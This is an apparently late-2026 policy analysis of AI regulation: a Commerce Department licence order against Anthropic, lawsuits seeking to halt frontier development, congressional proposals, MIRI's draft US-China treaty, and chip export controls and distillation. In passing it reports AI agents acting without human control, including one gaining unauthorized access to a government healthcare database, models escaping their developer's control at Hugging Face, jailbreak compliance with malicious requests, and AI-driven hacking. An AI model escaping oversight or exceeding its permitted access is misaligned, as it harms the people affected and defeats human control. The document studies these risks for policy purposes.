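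On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department did impose a licence requirement, but only on Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff in the United States, could use its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

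On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet these commitments (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

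This is the strongest evidence that Washington can compel a frontier developer. Without a new statute, the government got a leading company's best models taken offline the day it sent a letter, and it also obtained promises about future models. In late June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, although Altman said he didn't think this was the best process. No order forced OpenAI to comply, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government.

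The directive's legal basis was much weaker than its effect suggests. Commerce relied on export-control law, but the law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the grounds Commerce gave to impose a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person. The department had previously advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

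The procedure also had serious faults. Commerce did not publish the order or explain why it had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had already labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that this led to speculation that the government was targeting the company. Without a rule to consult, other developers could not know what would get their own models suspended. Just Security points out that unless the government is willing to consider broader safety regulation, one-off private directives may be the only tool Commerce has. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

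By the end of September the administration had returned to voluntary measures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms of the White House accord with six AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was also considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

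### Asking a court to stop development

A lawsuit could bind AI companies without action by Congress or the president. On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

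The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health or enjoyment. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence.

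Much of the evidence in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", along with similar warnings from Altman and Musk. It also lists recent incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including one in which an agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database.

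The suit would be hard to win. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm is in the future. The judge would also have to accept that building a model can be a nuisance before anyone outside the company uses it. An executive's warning is good evidence that the company knew of a danger, but it doesn't prove that the danger is imminent or that a halt is the right remedy. By 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

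State attorneys general may have a better chance, because they don't have to show that they were personally injured and can ask for less. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want courts to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, Claims Journal reports. OpenAI responded to Florida's request by pointing to its September pause and saying that policies should apply to the whole industry. That is a fair objection to regulating by lawsuit, because an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to continue.

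### What Congress could require

A federal statute could cover every American developer. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of one, the Great American AI Act. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the draft includes incident reporting and implies a budget of about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models.

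The companies have made more detailed proposals of their own. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. About a week later, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which uses the Federal Aviation Administration as its model. He went further in his November essay.

| Issue | OpenAI, June | Amodei, June | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | By CAISI before public release, once it has the capacity | By a qualified third party, for models above a compute threshold | By government agencies or organizations they license |
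| Power to block | None | Over releases, for four kinds of risk | Over releases and also internal training and use |
| Speed limit on AI-driven AI research | None, but regular measurement of progress | None, but tests for automated research | Yes, perhaps through a waiting period |
| Override of state law | Yes, for the same frontier risks | Not in his list of measures | Not among his five principles |
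| Liability | For severe harms, with no blanket exemption | Not in his list of measures | Not among his five principles |

The most important difference is the power to block a release. OpenAI would have CAISI evaluate a model and recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan objects that this rule is weakest when the agency is most overloaded, and suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead. She sees real value in avoiding a single government censor between a company and its users, but thinks OpenAI's design also removes the only means of blocking a release.

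Amodei would give the government the power to stop a release. In June he wanted to limit that power to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He reserved tougher measures for a time when AI looked more like nuclear material than an aircraft. By November, he wanted the government to have power over internal training too. Recursive self-improvement takes place inside a company before there is a product to release, so a law that applies only at release could come too late. His November proposal also calls for a well-defined administrative process to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions, which would rule out another episode like the one in June.

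The speed limit is harder to write into law. Amodei's waiting period would apply to models "with significantly greater capabilities", and someone would have to decide what "significantly" means. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop one with help from the companies that would be measured. A fixed number of days is easy to check, but a company could use the wait to prepare experiments and run them all at once when it ends.

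OpenAI's plan to override state law could leave developers with fewer binding duties than they have now until a federal system is ready. Congress could override SB 53 with a single sentence, but CAISI might need years to build the tests and train the assessors meant to replace it. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in place until the federal system is running.

Liability has a different weakness, which is that it gives a developer a reason to be careful only up to the amount the developer can pay. Anthropic told investors in November that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund. No lawsuit could recover losses on that scale from one company. Liability can discourage ordinary carelessness, but the government has to be able to act on the worst risks before they cause harm.

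### How far companies can resist or escape

American AI law so far suggests that companies can't always prevent regulation but can often weaken it. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year he signed SB 53, a weaker bill that is mainly about transparency and that Anthropic supported. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the version that became law reduced those limits to $1 million and $3 million. Neither state formally needed the companies' consent, but both ended up with laws that the leading developers could accept.

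Some of that influence is legitimate. Amodei says Anthropic favoured transparency laws at first because no one knew which tests would catch the real dangers, and early rules might have imposed pointless work while missing those dangers. Companies still know far more about their models than any regulator does. Whoever designs the tests will decide much of what the law means in practice, so Khan wants the government to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content.

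She also suggests a simpler way to depend less on industry. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess them itself instead of certifying a new industry of private auditors. Staffing would be the main difficulty. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. At that salary, CAISI's proposed $100 million a year would pay for at most 250 people, with nothing left for secure computing. That would be a large team compared with the six METR staff now inside Anthropic, though it would have to cover every developer. Congress could also spend more, so the shortage of expertise is partly a matter of political will. The law can also require companies to hand over data, even if it can't make their engineers work for the government.

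The threat to relocate is weaker than it sounds, because a developer that moves its headquarters is still bound by the EU Act and China's Measures if it sells in those markets. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to go. Companies do sometimes hold back products, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A safety law has hardly failed if a developer decides not to release a risky model, although a small country might lose access to useful technology without affecting how anyone trains it. A frontier developer that left the United States altogether would risk losing American customers and could still need American permission to buy advanced chips.

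A presidential veto is a more serious obstacle. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass, Stanton reports. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate on safety. A veto would show that political will was missing, perhaps partly because of industry lobbying, but not that the companies' consent was necessary, especially if Anthropic had supported the bill.

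Critics also worry that regulation will protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. Testing and audits cost a rich developer relatively little, but Khan compares them to a tollbooth for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. California and New York reduce this problem by sparing companies with revenue below $500 million from the heaviest duties, and public funding for evaluations would help more. But such exemptions need limits if a small company can build a dangerous model.

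Pacing could protect incumbents more directly. If the law allowed every developer to improve at the same maximum rate, whoever was ahead when it took effect would stay ahead, and at present that is Anthropic. A ceiling on capability would avoid this, because the leader would have to wait at the ceiling until it could show that its safeguards were good enough, while the others caught up. Congress could choose a ceiling even if the leader preferred a rate limit.

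## The case for a US-China agreement as the condition for real restraint

A limit that Congress set for American developers would not stop Alibaba or DeepSeek. Amodei's plan leaves coordination with authoritarian states until last. But if companies can't keep their promises and governments can't maintain their laws while the other country races ahead, then restraint depends on an agreement between the United States and China, and the plan's earlier steps mostly prepare for it.

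### The argument, premise by premise

In this argument, restraint means developing AI more slowly. A developer can publish risk reports and admit inspectors without doing so. If AI is about to take over most of the work of improving AI, people need time to learn how to control it, and developers can only provide that time by slowing down.

No single company can give up much without losing its place to rivals. By late July, the leaders of the American AI industry broadly agreed that none of them could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

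A national law can restrain all American developers at once, but it doesn't bind their foreign competitors. How much time it gains depends on the American lead, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put at about eight months in a 2026 report. If Chinese developers kept up their speed, the United States could stop for eight months or run at half speed for sixteen before China drew level. Either way, the delay would be eight months, which is less than the extra year or two Amodei wants.

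That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because followers learn from leaders and would slow down somewhat if the leader did. But even in Gan's model, the follower catches up in a year. That is at the low end of the time Amodei hopes for, and the United States would have given up its whole lead to get it.

The next premise is that the danger crosses borders. If a Chinese system escaped its developer's control, even a perfectly enforced American law would not protect Americans from it, and the reverse is also true. Sceptics reject the danger itself. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that American unemployment was only 4.3 percent despite predictions that AI would eliminate all jobs. That figure is weak evidence about loss of control, but anyone who thinks the danger is small has no reason to want a slowdown, with or without China.

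Finally, the argument assumes that the United States and China could bring other countries along. This is the least certain premise.

Together, the premises support the claim that long and expensive restraint depends on a US-China agreement, but they don't show that every useful measure does. Mowshowitz, who wants preparations for international coordination to begin now, also proposes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that any developer that fails safety tests be required to stop training until it passes. The United States could adopt that rule without China, and it would slow only the developers that failed.

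### What the employees asked for

Many people inside the industry accept much of this argument. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, came out on 28 July 2026. A copy of the list from that day shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

*Pacing the Frontier* applies the point about competitive pressure to countries as well as companies, and asks Washington to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Mowshowitz quotes a count that puts the signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. He noticed that SpaceX's AI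 division was conspicuously missing.

The employees asked for the capacity to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". The wording of their request covers widely different views, as their personal comments show. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, in the near future.

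An open letter from October 2025 went much further than the July statement, which leaves open when development may continue. The letter called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

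Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, accuses the employees of understating the danger. He says experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, yet the employees wrote that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is weak but thinks stronger wording would have lost important signatures. He is probably right. The statement is good evidence that senior people expect AI research to speed up and want to be able to slow it. But wording that a broad group can sign is poor evidence that its members would agree on when to slow down. The statement also provides no evidence about what Chinese developers would accept.

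### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay published seven weeks earlier, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out what a credible pause would require:

- Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each of them can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement specifies what triggers the pause and what lifts it.
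- It also specifies who adjudicates.

Each condition prevents one way the pause could fail. Without an agreed trigger, everyone can keep saying it is too early to pause. Without an end condition, no one knows how much they are giving up, and whoever resumes first gains an advantage. If no one can settle disputes, anyone can use an accusation of cheating as an excuse to race.

Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and systems existed to verify it. This is weaker than a conditional commitment because Anthropic "expects" rather than promises. It also names neither the other developers nor the terms, so a rival that wanted to accept would not know what to sign.

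Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, also notes that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's essay, although a global pause is impossible without Beijing. He expects China to refuse, and thinks its interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to weaken the American advantage. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai inferred from Anthropic's conditions that both the United States and China would have to take part. They also discussed the proposal as part of Anthropic's construction of a "safety narrative", so they did not necessarily trust the company.

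### MIRI's draft: a halt under joint American and Chinese control

Researchers at MIRI have drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which the researchers think could take decades. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and a technical body under the council would run it from day to day.

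| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only approved methods |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |
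| Research on better general-purpose training methods or better AI chips | Banned or monitored |

These limits are very strict. The ban on new training starts at a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's stricter rules and a hundredth of California's threshold. It would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyists would be affected. Running continuously, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

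The research ban is the most unusual part, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it. They include it because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, so a cap on compute alone would not last. They estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and no one would have to report it. The Institute for Progress thinks the factor may be ten or more, which would cut the time to two years or less.

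A country accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council orders an inspection, the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The council can then require more monitoring, make a violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The other members agree in advance not to retaliate, and the council reviews each action afterwards.

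This would work better against a small country than between the United States and China. The council orders inspections by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could veto an inspection of its own site. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and decide alone whether to act. Either nuclear power seems unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate after an airstrike on its territory. The realistic penalty between them is still that the agreement collapses and the race starts again.

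Members would treat countries that stay out as potential threats. They would normally refuse to sell these countries AI chips or the equipment to make them, and could take Protective Actions against them if they had credible evidence that the countries were working towards superintelligence. Countries that joined would get access to chips and the right to use them under supervision. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring, unless members decided to stop that too.

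A country could leave the agreement, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving. On paper, these terms make leaving harder than most treaties do, but a great power that had decided to leave might refuse to comply.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such an agreement the United States would give up its technological lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might leak secrets, and everyone would lose the benefits of better AI. They also say that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist. They outline a gradual route to one that starts with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, continues with secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and ends with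 verified limits.

One of their technical assumptions is out of date. They did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research, so they focused on stopping new training and left existing models running. They warned that models able to automate research would require more invasive controls on use. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. In an experiment published that April, Claude-based agents designed every test themselves and closed 97 percent of a performance gap on a safety problem, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers. People still chose the problem and how to score it, but a halt signed today would have to include controls on what existing models do as well as on the training of new ones.

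### The Institute for Progress: build the option first

The Institute for Progress wants governments to prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. It interprets "pacing" as an if-then rule. Experts would set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage the developer to move staff and compute to other work, such as making models safer, strengthening society's defences or bringing existing AI to more users. AI might still improve much faster than it does now.

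Two of the institute's 23 recommendations directly concern international cooperation. The first is for Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid capability growth. The two governments would also discuss which verification technologies to use and whether they or a third party would do the auditing. The second is for countries with national AI institutes to work together on guidelines and verification, partly because American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of compute in other countries.

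The United States would have to start the technical work at home. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical methods for verifying how others use AI chips. The institute therefore proposes a consortium of government and industry to build and test them. In one proposed contest, teams would sign mock agreements about how to use their chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

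This research affects which agreements governments can make. If inspectors can only tell whether a data centre is on or off, governments can only agree to switch it off. The institute warns that without better verification technology, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing. With better technology, governments could forbid a particular kind of dangerous research and let the rest continue.

The same report recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. The institute estimates that in the best case these and other measures could extend the American lead from eight months to more than two years, giving Washington more time and leverage. Gan's model offers some support for this approach, because in it cheating is easier to deter when the two sides are less equal. But China would be negotiating joint guidelines with a government that was trying to hold it back,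 and the further behind it fell, the more likely it would be to see an agreement to slow down as a way to keep it behind.

### Does "only if everyone does" mean never?

If the United States and China each promise to stop when everyone else stops, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word. Anthropic's version of this promise also depends on verification systems that do not exist, so China could not currently meet its condition even if it wanted to. Häggström's objection to making a longer wait depend on competitors applies here too.

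Defenders of this condition fear that stopping alone would hand the lead to the least cautious developers. That is a good reason not to stop alone for years, but it does not justify waiting to prepare. Governments can fund verification research, find out where the chips are and draft a trigger before anyone else agrees to anything. Anthropic promised in June to research the systems a pause would need and to organize talks with policymakers and other companies.

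A fair test of a conditional promise is whether the party making it works to bring the condition about, and whether the terms are clear enough for a rival to accept. Anthropic does reasonably well on the first part and badly on the second. Its six-week training delay also shows that a leading developer can exercise some restraint without any deal, contrary to the claim that nothing is possible without China.

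### Would a two-country deal bind anyone else?

Dean Ball thinks an agreement could start with just the United States and China, because other countries would follow them. Scher and colleagues also expect nearly all states to join, but they don't rely on it. They estimate that without global enforcement, a deal between the two countries would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

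The United States and China would need Taiwan and the Netherlands to cooperate from the first day. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Without their cooperation, the agreement could not keep chips from countries that refuse to join. Including Taiwan would be especially difficult because China claims the island. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Taiwan follows the treaty and accepts inspections without being a party.

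A US-China agreement would also have to apply to the two countries' companies abroad, or include the countries that host their computing. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. An agreement limited to data centres in the United States and China would not have covered that training run.

Other countries may also resent the arrangement. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could together amend the treaty for every member, while the others could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting where power over AI lies, and small councils do decide faster. But countries such as India or France might reasonably object to limits that two rivals can rewrite without their vote. The council can admit new members, and it would probably have to do so to meet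 this objection.

An agreement's purpose determines how much universal membership matters. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would fail completely if even one country outside it built superintelligence, but a deal to gain two years for safety research could still work if a country outside it were three years behind.

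### A halt or a slower pace?

Scher and colleagues want a halt because no one can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If developers keep going until they see the danger, they may have already built the system that causes it. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough. They also don't want to rely on AI to solve alignment, because early systems may be too weak for the job and stronger ones may already be unsafe.

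The Institute for Progress objects that slowing AI also delays medical cures, scientific discoveries and economic growth. It considers the risks serious but does not think automated research justifies a slowdown yet. It fears that a public frightened by a disaster would demand a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres, which would do more damage than a narrow rule prepared in advance.

Critics of a halt also worry that governments could abuse the power to track chips and monitor researchers. MIRI replies that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. MIRI may be right if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If it is far off, the world would be accepting decades of surveillance to prevent something that was not imminent.

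The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is and whether there will be a warning before a mistake becomes irreversible. A slower pace is enough if researchers can learn from each generation of models and fix its faults in time, but it only delays the first serious failure if that failure could be irreversible. The July incident at Hugging Face fits either view, since the models escaped their developer's control but were still weak enough for people to stop them.

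A halt is easier to check, because inspectors looking for any large training run have a simpler task than inspectors who must decide whether a permitted run is improving a model too quickly. But a halt requires each government to give up more, and for longer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day fear a secret foreign project so much that they abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

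The two camps could start with much the same work, since MIRI's early stages and the institute's recommendations both include locating AI chips, developing verification and opening talks between the US and China. They disagree about when strict limits should begin. MIRI would set them now, using numbers it calls best guesses, while the institute would wait for experts to define thresholds that no one has yet agreed on.

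## The case for keeping ahead of China and against a slowdown pact

MIRI and the Institute for Progress both want Washington and Beijing to be able to agree on limits. Other people think a slowdown pact would be a mistake even if the two governments could reach one. Some of them want the United States and its allies to get well ahead of China and then negotiate from strength, if at all. Others oppose any slowdown, whoever is ahead. A person can hold either view without the other. Amodei, for example, wants a secure lead over China but also a slower pace.

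### The lead-first argument

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes the fullest case for keeping ahead of China. Anthropic expects AI that transforms economies and armies to exist by 2028, and thinks the political system that builds it first will shape the rules for everyone else. AI could replace the people dictators have always needed to carry out surveillance and repression. A new model can also bring a sudden military advantage. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April, can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese developer had built it first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure.

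Anthropic also claims that a lead makes AI safer, because when rivals are level, companies rush to release models and governments hesitate to regulate. Chinese developers also publish less about safety. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. In a CAISI test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. In newer tests by British and American government institutes, Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot publishes the model's weights, so users could remove any safeguards it has.

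The case for staying ahead supports keeping chips from China. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that chips and the tools to make them are the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he writes that China has plenty of electricity and engineers and lags meaningfully only in compute. He also described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. That attack is a good reason to fear AI-enabled hacking but a weaker reason to value a lead, because the hackers were using an American model.

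The Trump administration's stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a phrase of the president's that the White House quotes in its AI action plan, *Winning the Race* (2025). The plan includes a programme to sell American chips and models to allies. John Moolenaar, the congressman who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, calls China "our foremost enemy" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

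Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls, which handicap its Chinese competitors. But it has also turned away customers by refusing, since September 2025, to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, anywhere in the world.

### Chip controls and the November rule

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Chhabra told the senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

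Washington has not applied the controls consistently. Chhabra asked the administration not to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best. Six days later, Trump announced that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds.

Smuggling is another weakness. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The December commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion.

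Until November, Chinese companies could also rent what they could not buy. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to press reports that Anthropic cites. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, which took effect three days later. The rule avoids the old doubt about whether remote access counts as an export, because it controls the chips instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main terms:

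- Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. Data centres that work together as one count together.
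- Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.
- Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because of the risk of diversion.

An H100 scores a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At full capacity, they would take around four years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP at which California's law applies. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to serve customers or train a modest model without needing a licence, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

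The rule may already be changing Chinese developers' plans. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, has missed its November date for a new flagship model, and the rule could delay the launch into 2027. These are anonymous accounts of what the companies expect, and Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model that it says performs like much larger ones.

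The administration is divided about how hard to press China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. A press release from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, attributes the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

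### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers and, where it can collect it, the reasoning behind them. This takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. It is a common technique and not itself illegal, but American developers forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions.

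In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Reuters has since reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

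Developers have done more to stop distillation than the government has. Anthropic now prevents users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that, by October, Washington had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. The following month, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended penalizing those who extract capabilities illicitly. The committee found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" depends on such extraction.

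If the committee is right, its finding supports pacing, because Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did. Blocking distillation would weaken this effect. China would fall further behind at first, but its later progress would depend less on how fast American companies moved.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to offer access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)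 adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The ministry says one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse. They could do that if Beijing used them to stop a dangerous model's weights from leaving the country, but they would not limit what Chinese companies build or use at home. The United States' November rule, by contrast, formally removed an export control on model weights that the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

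### How far behind is China?

Most estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones fall between six and twelve. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, a model from April, on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The gap may be narrower now, because since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch's index.

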